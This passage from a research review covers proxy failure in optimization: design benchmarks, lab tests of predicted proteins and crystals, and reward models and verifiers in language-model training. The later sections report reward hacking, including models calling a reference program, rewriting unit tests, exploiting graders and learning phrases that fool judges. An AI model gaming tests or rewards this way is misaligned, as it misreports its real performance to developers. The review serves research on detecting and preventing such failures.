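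### Twenty-five methods on the same tasks

In September 2026 Qian and colleagues compared 25 methods on five Design-Bench tasks, again scoring the best of 128 designs. This table shows some of the results, averaged over eight runs. A score of 1 means the design is as good as the best one in the full dataset, part of which Design-Bench hides from the methods.

| Method | Ant | D'Kitty | Superconductor | TF-Bind-8 | TF-Bind-10 | Mean rank |
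|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best design in the visible data | 0.565 | 0.884 | 0.400 | 0.439 | 0.467 | – |
| UGTL (sequences) | 0.958 | 0.955 | 0.535 | 0.956 | 0.674 | 3.1 |
| Learning to rank | 0.920 | 0.958 | 0.509 | 0.977 | 0.655 | 4.8 |
| COMs | 0.916 | 0.949 | 0.460 | 0.953 | 0.644 | 10.3 |
| Naive ascent | 0.273 | 0.853 | 0.510 | 0.969 | 0.646 | 12.0 |
| MINs (score to design) | 0.906 | 0.939 | 0.464 | 0.910 | 0.633 | 14.0 |
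| BONET (sequences) | 0.921 | 0.949 | 0.390 | 0.798 | 0.575 | 16.5 |

Naive ascent came 11th by mean rank, ahead of eleven methods designed for this problem. That doesn't make it safe, because mean rank doesn't measure the size of a failure. On Ant, its best robot was half as good as one already in the data. MINs and BONET ranked lower overall but improved on both robots.

Learning to rank also climbs the gradient of a surrogate, so comparing it with naive ascent roughly shows the effect of changing the loss. With learning to rank, the score rose from 0.273 to 0.920 on Ant and from 0.853 to 0.958 on D'Kitty. On the other three tasks, the two methods' scores were within 0.01. COMs show a similar pattern, except that they did worse than naive ascent on Superconductor. Extremal failure ranges from severe to hardly noticeable across these tasks, and both methods help mainly where it is severe.

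Rankings also depend on which tasks and competing methods are included. Yao and colleagues' critic method, GABO, had the best average rank in their own comparison but came 24th in Qian and colleagues' comparison. Its scores were similar on the two tasks used in both comparisons, at 0.72 in both for D'Kitty, and 0.95 and 0.93 for TF-Bind-8. Much of the difference in rank came from the other tasks, such as Ant, where it scored 0.038. UGTL's first place also comes from a comparison by its own developers.

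### When the scorer is another learned model

For GFP, UTR and Superconductor, Design-Bench scores new designs with a model fitted to measurements, rather than making and measuring each design. This scoring model may fail on extreme designs, just as the surrogate does. If the two models were trained on similar data, they may overrate the same designs, and the benchmark will then record a success.

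Surana, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident Oracles*, tested the scorers for GFP and UTR. UTR sequences are stretches of DNA that affect how much protein a cell makes. The highest measured score in the UTR dataset is 0.73, but the UTR scorer gave 0.78 to a sequence made entirely of the letter A and 0.86 to one made entirely of T. Nobody has measured those two sequences, but it would be surprising if they beat all 280,000 measured ones.

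Surana and colleagues then retrained the scorers with different random seeds, a change that shouldn't affect which search method looks best. Across five versions of the GFP scorer, three different methods came first. Changing the scorer's architecture changed the rankings more. One method, GFN-AL, was tenth of twelve under two scorers and first under another, while a form of Bayesian optimization went from last to second.

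They also checked whether the proposed proteins were biologically plausible, meaning that five properties, such as weight and stability, fell within the range of the middle 99% of known variants. Only 5.5% of GFN-AL's proteins passed, and none from Bayesian optimization did. So the two methods that ranked highest on this scorer had proposed proteins quite unlike those it was trained on. A protein that fails the check might still glow, but there is good reason to distrust its score.

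Agreement between scorers isn't enough either, because they can share the same errors, as the members of an ensemble can. On UTR, a method called BootGen came first under all five seeds, yet a similar check rated fewer than 30% of its sequences as plausible.

A learned scorer can also hide real differences. Eight of the ten methods in Trabucco and colleagues' comparison scored either 0.864 or 0.865 on GFP. Surana and colleagues suggest this is because the measured proteins fall into a dim group and a bright group, and the scorers may have learned little more than which group a protein belongs to. The Superconductor scorer is a random forest, an average of many decision trees. It therefore can't predict a temperature higher than the highest in its training data, so no method could get credit for a record-breaking material.

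To measure such errors directly, Surana and colleagues used TF-Bind-8, whose dataset gives the measured binding strength of all 65,536 possible eight-letter DNA sequences. They trained a scorer like the UTR one on 1% of the sequences and compared its predictions with the measurements for the other 99%. The errors were especially large for the sequences that actually bind best and worst, and a search for the best sequence depends on those predictions.

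### When the score is exact

Design-Bench scores TF-Bind-8 designs by looking up their measured values, and robot designs by running a simulator. Gains over the best visible design remain large on these tasks, so learned scorers didn't create all of the reported progress. On Ant, UGTL scored 0.958, compared with 0.565 for the best visible robot and slightly more for the best robot in the hidden data. Progress since 2021 is smaller. UGTL beat COMs by 0.042 on Ant, 0.006 on D'Kitty and 0.003 on TF-Bind-8. Its largest gain, 0.075, was on Superconductor, the only one of the five tasks scored by a random forest.

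TF-Bind-8 is also easier than it looks. Methods are given only the lower-scoring half of all possible sequences, so any sequence outside the data scores higher than every sequence in it. The best of 128 unseen sequences drawn at random would typically be in the top 0.4% of all sequences. That would be a useful baseline, but neither of the two 2026 comparisons includes it.

The task tests the search better when each method can submit only one sequence. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, naive ascent's sequence scored 0.429 on average and the COM's scored 0.439, the same as the best sequence in the data. A random unseen sequence would have scored higher than either. Simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes and gradually stops accepting bad ones, scored 0.807 using a learned surrogate with no special protection.

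Yao and colleagues also used the Branin function, a standard test with two inputs and a known formula. Its highest value is about −0.4.

| Method | One design | Best of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Best design in the data | −13.0 | −13.0 |
| Naive ascent | −245.1 | −115.3 |
| COMs | −3,099 | −1,981 |
| Simulated annealing | −9.6 | −7.4 |
| Bayesian optimization | −11.0 | −0.4 |
| GABO (critic) | −2.6 | −0.5 |

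The function never falls below about −308 inside the square where people normally use it, so the COM search must have left the square. A simple limit on the inputs would have prevented most of that loss. Conservative training was meant to keep the search from straying too far, but here it did worse than no protection. Plain Bayesian optimization reached the maximum with 128 attempts.

Kim and colleagues caution that functions like Branin are smoother than most real problems. Changing one amino acid can ruin a protein, but the Branin function has no such abrupt changes. Success on it is therefore weak evidence that a method will work in a laboratory, although failure on such a simple function is still a reason to doubt the method.

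Staying close to the data can also mean missing better designs. In Qian and colleagues' comparison, CMA-ES had the best average score on Ant, 1.712, compared with 0.958 for UGTL. That average was also higher than the score of any robot in the hidden data. CMA-ES is a general-purpose search that repeatedly samples designs around the best ones so far, and it has no protection against the surrogate's errors. Its results varied widely between runs, and in Trabucco and colleagues' earlier test its median robot scored −0.045. CMA-ES might be a reasonable choice for this task if an engineer can build and test 128 robots, but not if they can build only one.

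## What happened when optimized designs were tested

Many of the benchmark scores above came from fitted models or simulators. Tests of a model's top picks are more informative than tests of random designs, because the model's errors do the most damage among its top picks. Ma and Zhao (2026) prove in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* that if a model's errors average zero, have typical size σ and have tails no heavier than a bell curve's, it overrates its top pick of N candidates by at most 2σ√(ln N) on average. The bound is 5.3σ for a thousand candidates and 7.4σ for a million.

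Rare errors are also easy to miss. If a model badly overrates one candidate in 1,000, a check of 100 random candidates will fail to find one about 90% of the time. A search through 1,000 candidates will include at least one such candidate about 63% of the time, and may well choose it. On tasks where Ma and Zhao knew every candidate's true value, the rank correlation between a model's R-squared and its regret was as low as 0.33. Checking the model's own top picks tracked the quality of its choices much better, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94.

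### Molecules scored by a second model

Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization*, tested optimized molecules with other models instead of in a laboratory. They used three small datasets of molecules that do or don't act on a particular protein. They split each dataset randomly into halves and trained a random forest on one. A molecule's score was the share of the forest's trees that classified it as active. Three programs then searched for molecules with high scores.

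Two control models scored the same molecules. One was trained on the same half of the data as the model guiding the search, but with a different random seed. The other was trained on the remaining half. As the search raised the guiding model's score, the control scores levelled off at much lower values and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the search was exploiting quirks of one model and its training data.

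Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, objected that nobody had checked whether the models gave similar scores to ordinary molecules. They set aside a tenth of each dataset, added close variants of those molecules, and found that the models' scores differed widely before any optimization. Among the highest-scoring molecules, the average difference between the first model and the model trained on the other half of the data was about 0.3. For the protein EGFR, the top molecules scored 0.5 to 0.6 with the first model and below 0.2 with the other. That dataset had only 40 active molecules, so each model was trained on about 20.

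The control scores during the search were within the range expected from this earlier disagreement. Much of the gap may therefore be regressional, because with so few data, a high score was partly luck even among familiar molecules.

Langevin and colleagues then built models that agreed on held-out molecules. For one dataset they divided similar molecules evenly between the halves, and for another they changed the settings of the forests. With these models, the gap almost disappeared. However, they also started the searches from molecules similar to the training data, whereas Renz and colleagues had started from random molecules in a large public database. So the result doesn't show how models that agree on familiar molecules would behave in a search that starts far from those molecules.

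Even when the models agreed, the molecules weren't necessarily useful. One search program produced repeated tetrazole rings and long chains with sulphur–sulphur bonds, which no medicinal chemist would want in a drug. Neither group made any of the molecules, so the experiments only compared proxies with each other, not with the goal.

### Proteins made in the laboratory

Chase Freschlin, Sarah Fahlberg and colleagues compared predictions with test results in *Neural network extrapolation to distant regions of the protein fitness landscape* (2024). They trained several kinds of neural network on measurements of how well variants of GB1, a small bacterial protein, bind to antibodies. They then used the networks to design variants that differed from the natural protein by varying amounts, and tested thousands of them.

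Simple networks did best at designing strong binders close to the natural protein. Convolutional networks, which look for local patterns in a sequence, could design proteins much further from it that still folded but no longer bound to antibodies. They had apparently learned something about folding, but not about binding, that held far from the data. An ensemble of convolutional networks designed good binders more reliably, but again only near the natural protein. This is good evidence for extremal Goodhart, since the same networks succeeded near the data and failed far from it.

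Distance from the tested designs doesn't by itself determine whether a new design works, though. In *Deep diversification of an AAV capsid protein by machine learning* (2021), Drew Bryant, Ali Bashir and colleagues redesigned a stretch of 28 amino acids in the shell of a virus used for gene therapy. Of 201,426 variants, 110,689 (55%) formed working shells, and more than 57,000 of these had 12 to 29 changes. But Bryant and colleagues wanted varied shells that still worked, which is less demanding than finding the best possible one.

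Repeated measurement can also help. In *Lab-in-the-loop therapeutic antibody design with deep learning*, Nathan Frey, Isidro Hötzel and colleagues (2025) designed and tested more than 1,800 antibody variants against four targets over four rounds, using each round's results to choose the next designs. For every target, they found variants that bound 3 to 100 times better than the antibody they started from. They didn't compare this with a single round, so we can't tell from this study how much of the gain came from the extra rounds.

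### Predicted crystals

A crystal is stable if no mixture of other compounds with the same overall composition has lower energy. Chemists estimate these energies with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum-mechanical calculation. At Google DeepMind, Merchant and colleagues trained a network called GNoME to predict DFT results so they could screen far more candidates than with DFT alone (*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, 2023). They ran DFT on the promising candidates, added the results to the training data and searched again.

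In the first round, density functional theory (DFT) calculations confirmed fewer than 6% of the structures that the network predicted to be stable. After six rounds, they confirmed more than 80%. The search added 381,000 crystals to the roughly 48,000 that researchers had already calculated to be stable. Because DFT calculations checked each new crystal, few of the network's extrapolation errors reached the final list.

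DFT is itself a proxy for whether a crystal will form in a furnace. The usual calculations describe a perfectly ordered crystal at absolute zero, with each element in its own fixed positions. In many real crystals, two similar metals share the same positions at random, which chemists call disorder. Heat favours this. In Mg₃NiO₄, for example, mixing the magnesium and nickel completely at random lowers the free energy by about 31 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per atom at 1,000°C. In their later releases, Merchant and colleagues count a crystal as stable if it is within 1 meV per atom of the lowest energy, so an effect of 31 meV can easily change whether a crystal counts as stable.

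The search also led to crystals where disorder is more likely. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) used a model to judge which GNoME crystals chemists could make. Of the four-element crystals that passed, 81% contained three or more metals, compared with 23% of the four-element crystals chemists have made. Most of those metal-rich crystals contained two metals of similar size, which can easily swap places. This is an optimizer-induced shift combined with model insufficiency, because leaving out disorder matters more for the crystals the search found than for the simpler compounds chemists already know.

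### The autonomous laboratory

A group at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) that A-Lab, a laboratory run by robots and AI, had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. The group used the Materials Project database to choose targets that DFT predicted to be stable or nearly so, and cross-checked them against Google DeepMind's data. Models trained on published recipes proposed ingredients and temperatures. Robots mixed and heated the powders, then measured how the product scattered X-rays, and software compared the resulting pattern with those of known and predicted crystals.

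Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the results and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They found at least one problem in 35 of the 36 products listed as full successes, two of which had needed human help. Some products had several problems:

| Problem | Products affected, of 36 | Where the error arose |
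|---|---|---|
| The model's X-ray pattern fits the measured one very poorly | 18 | Identifying the product |
| The analysis used a different structure from the predicted one | 8 | Identifying the product |
| No sign of the predicted order, and a disordered version was already known | 24 | Prediction and identification |
| The compound was already in the literature | 3 | Checking for novelty |

Mg₃NiO₄ is one of the 24. If its metals were ordered as predicted, its X-ray pattern would have an extra peak near 21°, but the measured pattern has none. The spacing of its atoms exactly matches that expected for a random mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, which chemists have studied for years. Five other products were probably disordered lead–antimony oxides that chemists had described in the 1980s.

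A computer check could have flagged that A-Lab's materials might not be new. *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance* describes a program that took a few seconds to find close matches for all 43 of A-Lab's full and partial successes in a database of known crystals. Two of the 43 were already in the database with the same composition.

Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, replied to early criticism that a human could analyse the X-ray patterns better, but that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, according to Chemistry World (2024). In an *Author Correction* in January 2026, Szymanski and colleagues said that "new" had meant new to the platform and not necessarily new to science. They also reanalysed the patterns by hand. They now count 36 successes out of 57 targets, with four more inconclusive. (These are not the same 36 that Leeman and colleagues examined.)

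Szymanski and colleagues still count a partly disordered version of the target as a success, because its composition and basic structure match the prediction. But Leeman and colleagues point out that often only the predicted order distinguished the target from a known compound. A-Lab's record is therefore reasonable evidence that DFT can identify compositions that will form, but poor evidence that it can predict new crystals.

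Szymanski and colleagues attribute 13 of A-Lab's 17 failures to experimental problems, mostly reactions that were too slow, one to a target that was never predicted to be fully stable, and three to errors in the calculations. For example, DFT calculations wrongly predict that LaMnO₃, a well-known compound, is highly unstable, which makes its competitor La₅Mn₅O₁₆ look stable. A-Lab tried to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆ and kept getting LaMnO₃. A search for stable crystals tends to select compounds affected by such errors, because underestimating one compound's stability makes its competitors look more stable.

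Later tests suggest that disorder is a wider problem. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, tried to make 34 predicted three-element compounds by melting the ingredients together with an electric arc. Most didn't form in the predicted structure but came out as disordered versions or mixtures of several compounds. Some of the predicted structures might still form by another method.

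Researchers used Microsoft's crystal generator, MatterGen, to design a material with a stiffness (bulk modulus) of 200 gigapascals, and it generated TaCr₂O₆. They made a disordered version and measured 169 gigapascals. Juelsholt argues in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* that this was a known compound from MatterGen's training data. If so, the fairly accurate prediction is little evidence of how the generator performs on unfamiliar crystals.

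### Glider wings

Fath Lipaei and colleagues, whose search stayed close to its training examples, ran the most orderly test. They sampled 16,384 wing shapes and found 2,998 that met their requirements. They narrowed these to the 198 that no other wing beat on all three objectives (drag, bending load and stability), then fixed a final list of 20 before running any new simulations.

Each of the 20 wings was then simulated at three speeds. In 58 of the 60 simulations, all 14 quantities used in the search fell within the model's joint 95% intervals, and the wings met the design limits in all 60. No wing did worse on any objective than the model's cautious estimate.

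The new simulations used the same program that had produced the training data, so they show that the model predicted the program's output well, but not that the wings would fly well. The program assumes that air flows smoothly over the wing, so it would miss any problem caused by the flow separating from the surface. The search was also fairly mild, because it chose from a sample of shapes instead of repeatedly adjusting a shape to improve the model's prediction.

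### Distance, new measurements and physical knowledge

The glider wings, the best GB1 designs and Langevin and colleagues' molecules all came from searches that began or stayed near known examples. Only the GB1 study directly tested the effect of distance from known examples. The virus shells show that a model can sometimes work far from the natural sequence when the goal is modest.

New measurements help if they test the part of the prediction that is wrong. GNoME's improvement over six rounds shows how much they can help. A-Lab also used its results, but to improve its recipes, not to revise the predictions of which crystals were stable.

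Fath Lipaei and colleagues built physical knowledge into their model by using exact formulas for how forces depend on speed and wing size, so the network didn't have to learn these from data. GNoME learned its physics from DFT calculations, including their errors. More of these calculations would make the network agree with DFT more closely, but couldn't teach it about disorder, which they leave out.

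## Whether learned proxies fail sooner than hand-written ones

A hand-written proxy may hold over a wider range than a learned one if it is a law of physics. An exact formula for how the force on a wing depends on speed still holds at speeds nobody has simulated, while a network fitted to simulations may not. But most hand-written proxies are rules such as "the program passes these tests" or "the cars move fast on average", which can fail in ways that the people who wrote them did not foresee.

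To compare learned and hand-written proxies fairly, researchers would give both the same goal, apply the same amount of optimization, and record how much it takes before the goal value starts to fall and how far it falls. Few studies do this. AI developers usually write rules for goals that a program can check, such as the right answer to a sum, and train reward models for goals that it can't, such as helpfulness. Learned proxies therefore tend to get the harder goals, so simply counting failures would bias the comparison against them.

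Most of the evidence comes from AI training, where the proxy is either a reward model or a rule-based verifier (a hand-written program that checks an AI system's output). Researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns a high reward without doing what its developers wanted.

### Reward models pushed past their data

Fluri and colleagues proved that a reward model can be accurate on average and still greatly overrate a rare answer. The optimizer has many ways to reach such answers because it controls every word the reward model scores.

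The best-known measurements are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive for the experiment, so Gao and colleagues replaced them with ratings from a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label the better answer in 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels. Finally, they optimized a language model against each smaller reward model and tracked the gold model's scores for its answers.

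Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized language model and the original. The gold score R, which starts at zero, closely followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

A larger α makes the score rise faster at first, and a larger β makes it turn down sooner. Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart. They fitted the best-of-n curve to results for up to 1,000 draws, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

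For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, best-of-n reaches its highest gold score at d = 2.5, after about 1,400 draws. The score would fall back to zero at d = 5, which would take about 200 billion draws. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the original model. With reinforcement learning, the gold score returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaked.

β shrank smoothly as reward models grew, so developers could predict how much a larger one would help. The size of the language model hardly affected the failure. The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence with 6 billion parameters as with 1.2 billion, and the gap between the proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

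The gold model, like the learned scorers in Design-Bench, may share errors with the models it tests. If so, human ratings would start to fall sooner than the gold score did.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran a similar experiment with newer models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and they trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. For each reward model, they chose the best of up to 8,192 answers and recorded the highest gold score they reached. This peak grew in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. If the peak were exactly proportional to √(log M), increasing M from a thousand to a million would raise it by only 41%.

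For the smallest reward models, log M fitted almost as well as the square root of M, so the exact formula is uncertain, but with either formula extra data soon bring little benefit. Aouad and colleagues also derive the square-root law from a simple model of choosing among answers with random values. That model explains why the gain stops growing but not why it would reverse, because its proxy always scores an answer at its expected value given the data. Real reward models lack this property far from their data.

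Reward models for reasoning have also failed. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards for language models. Several concern process reward models, which score each step of a solution. When researchers trained a language model against one of these reward models, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared once they rephrased the answers, so much of the gain had come from wording. Agrawal and colleagues used a process reward model to score whole solutions, and accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 71% to 31%.

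### Hand-written rewards and more capable agents

A hand-written reward can fail because its author forgot something or gave it too little weight. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote nine faulty rewards for simulations of road traffic, an epidemic, insulin treatment and the video game Riverraid. They trained agents with networks of different sizes on each faulty reward, then scored the agents on the true reward. The table shows how the results changed as the networks got larger.

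| Simulation | Fault in the reward | Did the true reward fall? | Was the change sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a junction | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | No | No |
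| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | A penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

In the average-speed case, the agent controls cars that have to merge onto a busy highway. Agents with small networks learned to merge while slowing the other cars only slightly. Agents with larger networks learned to stop their cars before the junction, so that the cars on the highway, which were much more numerous, never had to slow down. Average speed went up, but so did average commuting time, because the people in the stopped cars were stuck.

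Changes other than network size also produced this result. In Riverraid, when the proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement, the true reward rose and then fell during training, although network size made no difference. In one traffic simulation, finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward and left the proxy reward about the same.

In most cases the faulty reward and the true one were strongly correlated, even in fully trained agents, so the correlation gave little warning.

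Pan and colleagues made these rewards faulty on purpose, so five failures out of nine isn't an estimate of how often hand-written rewards fail. Some of the failures also depend on what you count as the goal. In the insulin simulation, the "true" reward measures the cost to a patient with little money and the faulty one measures the risk to health, so many people would prefer the agent that counted as a failure.

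There is some evidence that hand-written proxies give less warning before they fail. Gao and colleagues found smooth curves, which let them predict the failure of reward models from smaller experiments. In Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation the change was sudden, and a developer who tested only small agents would have seen nothing wrong. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Pan and colleagues varied the size of their agents by a factor of a hundred or more, while Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes of language model.

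Unit tests are hand-written proxies too. When a human programmer's code passes a good set of tests, it usually works, because few programmers write code just to pass the tests. An optimizer that searches for passing code will also find code that passes without working.

*Kevin* (2025) describes training a model to write code for graphics processors whose output had to match a reference program's. Early versions of the model often produced code that called the reference program. The developers switched to a more capable base model, but it sometimes rewrote only the easy operations and left the one worth speeding up unchanged. They then gave zero reward to any code that used the reference library's operations.

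Part of the explanation is in how such training assigns credit. Many methods score each answer against others to the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of rewards

If eight of sixteen answers pass, each passing answer gets an advantage of 1, but if only one passes, its advantage is 3.9. On a problem too hard for the model, the one passing answer may well be a cheat, and training then reinforces it strongly.

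More capable models therefore cheated less in this case, but in Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation the larger networks were the ones that failed. Capability helps a model both do the task and find loopholes, so the result depends on which it does first.

Loopholes in tests are common. Gupta and Joshi cite an attack on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. The attack found a repair that was known to be wrong but passed the tests for 28.5% of the sampled tasks. In tool-use tasks graded by scripts, 13 leading models exploited the grader at rates from 0% to 22.3%.

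The worst results occur when an agent can change the tests. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, one small model ended up changing the tests in 99.9% of its attempts and solving only 1.2% of the problems. But Khalifa and colleagues found that only two of eight models learned to do this from reinforcement learning alone. A loophole can also inflate the proxy without harming the goal. When Zhang and colleagues trained on tests that let some wrong programs through, the training reward rose by about 8 points, but accuracy on separate problems stayed about the same.

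Rules can also be too narrow even when nobody tampers with them. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that a program that checks only the final answer rewards a lucky guess with made-up reasoning as much as a sound derivation. A proof checker avoids this, but it certifies only the formal statement, which may be a wrong translation of the original problem.

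### Rules and learned judges on the same mathematics

The Chinese company DeepSeek used rule-based rewards for much of its reasoning training. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it used rules wherever possible because they are "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". It kept learned reward models for tasks such as creative writing and for answers too free-form for a rule to check. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), on the company's later reasoning model, describes reward hacking against a helpfulness reward model as performance on complex reasoning got worse.

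This experience supports DeepSeek's choice but doesn't settle whether learned proxies generally fail sooner than hand-written ones. Helpfulness has no answer key, so nobody could have written an exact rule for it. A rough rule might have failed sooner than the reward model did.

Mathematics allows a fairer comparison, because a set of rules and a language model can mark the same answers against the same key. A language model used in this way is often called a judge. Cai and colleagues, whose results Gupta and Joshi report, tested both on the problem set MATH-500:

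| Verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 0% | 10.4% |
| Language model | 33.6% | 16.2% |

Learned verifiers differ a lot, however. On other problems, where researchers made the wrong answers by altering right ones, the reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) examined three popular rule-based verifiers. More than 99% of the answers the verifiers accepted were right, but they rejected 14% of right answers on average. That rate was higher when a stronger model wrote the answers, and it was 22% on the most difficult set of problems and above 40% on general science questions. *TinyV* (2025) traces most such mistakes to ordinary words in the answer or the answer key, which the rules can't interpret.

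Hand-written verifiers also get worse as optimization moves away from familiar cases, but mainly by failing to reward good answers. Learned judges can get worse in a more dangerous way, by accepting wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge with no answer key that caught 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one.

Hand-written rules can fail this way too. One set of checks accepts answers that are off by one whenever the right answer is 10,000 or more, probably because it allows a fixed percentage of error. The allowance is harmless for small numbers, so this is a small case of extremal Goodhart.

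### How verifier errors affect training

Suppose a verifier makes its mistakes at random, accepting a share ρ⁺ of wrong answers and rejecting a share ρ⁻ of right ones. A right answer then earns the reward with probability 1 − ρ⁻ and a wrong one with probability ρ⁺. The difference,

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

measures how much the reward favours right answers. For Cai and colleagues' rules J is 0.90, and for their language model it is 0.50. In a simple theory by Rad and colleagues, the speed of learning is proportional to J, so training with the language model would take a little under twice as long but would still improve accuracy.

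Some models tolerate a lot of random error. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions in one model's training, which lowers J to 0.2, and the model still reached 72% on MATH-500, compared with 76% without errors. Another model collapsed when they reversed 30%.

Errors in a verifier can badly damage training when the model can learn to trigger them. Egashira and colleagues altered a rule-based verifier for arithmetic so that it also accepted any answer containing a certain word. The model learned to use the word, and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with the correct verifier. With a different trigger, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did no such damage, because the model didn't learn to use it.

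The verifier in this experiment was hand-written, so a collapse doesn't require a learned proxy. But language models come with triggers nobody put there. Some judges accept answers that contain only a punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model with such a judge, 94% of the model's outputs became the same phrase. Li and colleagues found that five of ten training runs in mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

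Huang and colleagues compared rules and judges during training, starting each run from the same language model. They used a judge only for answers the rules had rejected, so it could add acceptances but not remove any. One judge was an ordinary language model, and the other was the same model after extra training as a verifier. The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests, using the best version saved during each run.

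| Verifier used in training | Average score |
|---|---|
| No training | 41.0 |
| Rules | 55.0 |
| Rules and ordinary judge | 57.3 |
| Rules and specially trained judge | 55.6 |

The ordinary judge recovered 49% of the right answers that the rules had missed, and the specially trained one recovered 62%. But the language model learned to exploit the specially trained judge. Gupta and Joshi report that this judge's reward diverged from the verdicts of a stronger reference model after about 450 steps. Accuracy on a fixed set of answers was therefore a poor guide to which judge would resist exploitation.

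Even so, the best version from that run scored slightly higher than the best one trained with rules alone. The learned judge was useful until it failed, and a developer with an independent test could have stopped training before then. Judges that give a verdict without writing out their reasoning resisted simple tricks much better, and Huang and colleagues saw no reward hacking when they trained with one such judge.

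*SeekJudge* (2026) reports a similar comparison for agents that operate a computer. Three learned judges each served as the reward in separate runs, while hand-written checks scored the same attempts. Over 75 training steps, the pass rate according to the judge rose more than the pass rate according to the checks, by 2.9, 4.2 or 25.0 points depending on the judge. The comparison can't reveal faults in the checks, because it uses them as the ground truth.

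### Reusing and repairing a reward

A learned reward can look better than it is if researchers test it only on the agent that trained alongside it. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) froze learned rewards and used them to train new agents from scratch. In one task, the agents had to make a simulated two-legged animal run. When the researchers gave the original agent more training between rounds of feedback, it performed better, but the new agents performed worse.

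The number of comparisons was the same in both cases. McKinney and colleagues suggest that with a well-trained first agent, nearly all the comparisons were between good runs, so the reward gave poor guidance to an untrained agent. If so, this failure comes from distribution shift but isn't extremal, because it starts with clumsy behaviour rather than very high scores.

Their second task was closer to extremal Goodhart. An agent earned reward for staying in one of two rooms, so the data contained little about the other room, and a single network sometimes predicted very high rewards there. New agents trained on such a network performed inconsistently, and many earned almost nothing. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the first agent. Both tasks are simple, and in the two-room task the researchers didn't find that training the first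 agent more made the problem worse.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, compared learning a reward from scratch with repairing a hand-written one. They used the traffic, epidemic and insulin simulations and a small grid world in which an agent waters tomatoes. (For insulin they made health the goal and cost the faulty reward, the reverse of Pan and colleagues' choice.) In the repair method,

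new reward = hand-written reward + learned correction

The method compares runs by the current agent with runs by a reference agent. When the hand-written reward ranks a pair wrongly, the correction mostly lowers the reward for the worse run and leaves the rest unchanged.

Agents trained on the repaired rewards did at least as well as those trained on rewards learned from scratch in all four simulations, and the repair usually needed far fewer comparisons. Rewards learned from scratch were also less stable, and agents trained on them sometimes got worse with more comparisons. The hand-written rewards had produced very poor behaviour before the repair, but they were still good starting points. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues started from a random network instead of a hand-written reward, the repair failed in the grid world.

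The repaired rewards also passed a test like the one McKinney and colleagues used. New agents trained on these rewards in the three larger simulations did nearly as well as possible. With much longer training, performance held up in the traffic and epidemic simulations but eventually fell in the insulin simulation. A program with access to the true reward made all the comparisons, and human raters would probably be less consistent.

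*AutoRule* (2025) combines the two kinds in another way, by having a language model extract rules from its reasoning about people's preferences. Over two passes through the training data, a model trained with these rules showed less reward hacking than the baselines, including on prompts unlike the training data. The evidence is limited because it comes from one run with the rules and three without.

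Developers can also keep a reward model up to date by collecting new ratings during training. The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted for reinforcement learning implies that retraining the reward model k times at equal distances would add β × d × log k to the gold score. Retraining four times would add about 1.4 × β × d, so retraining helps most where the gold score would otherwise have fallen most steeply. Gao and colleagues derived this under simplifying assumptions and didn't test it.

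### Conditions that favour each kind

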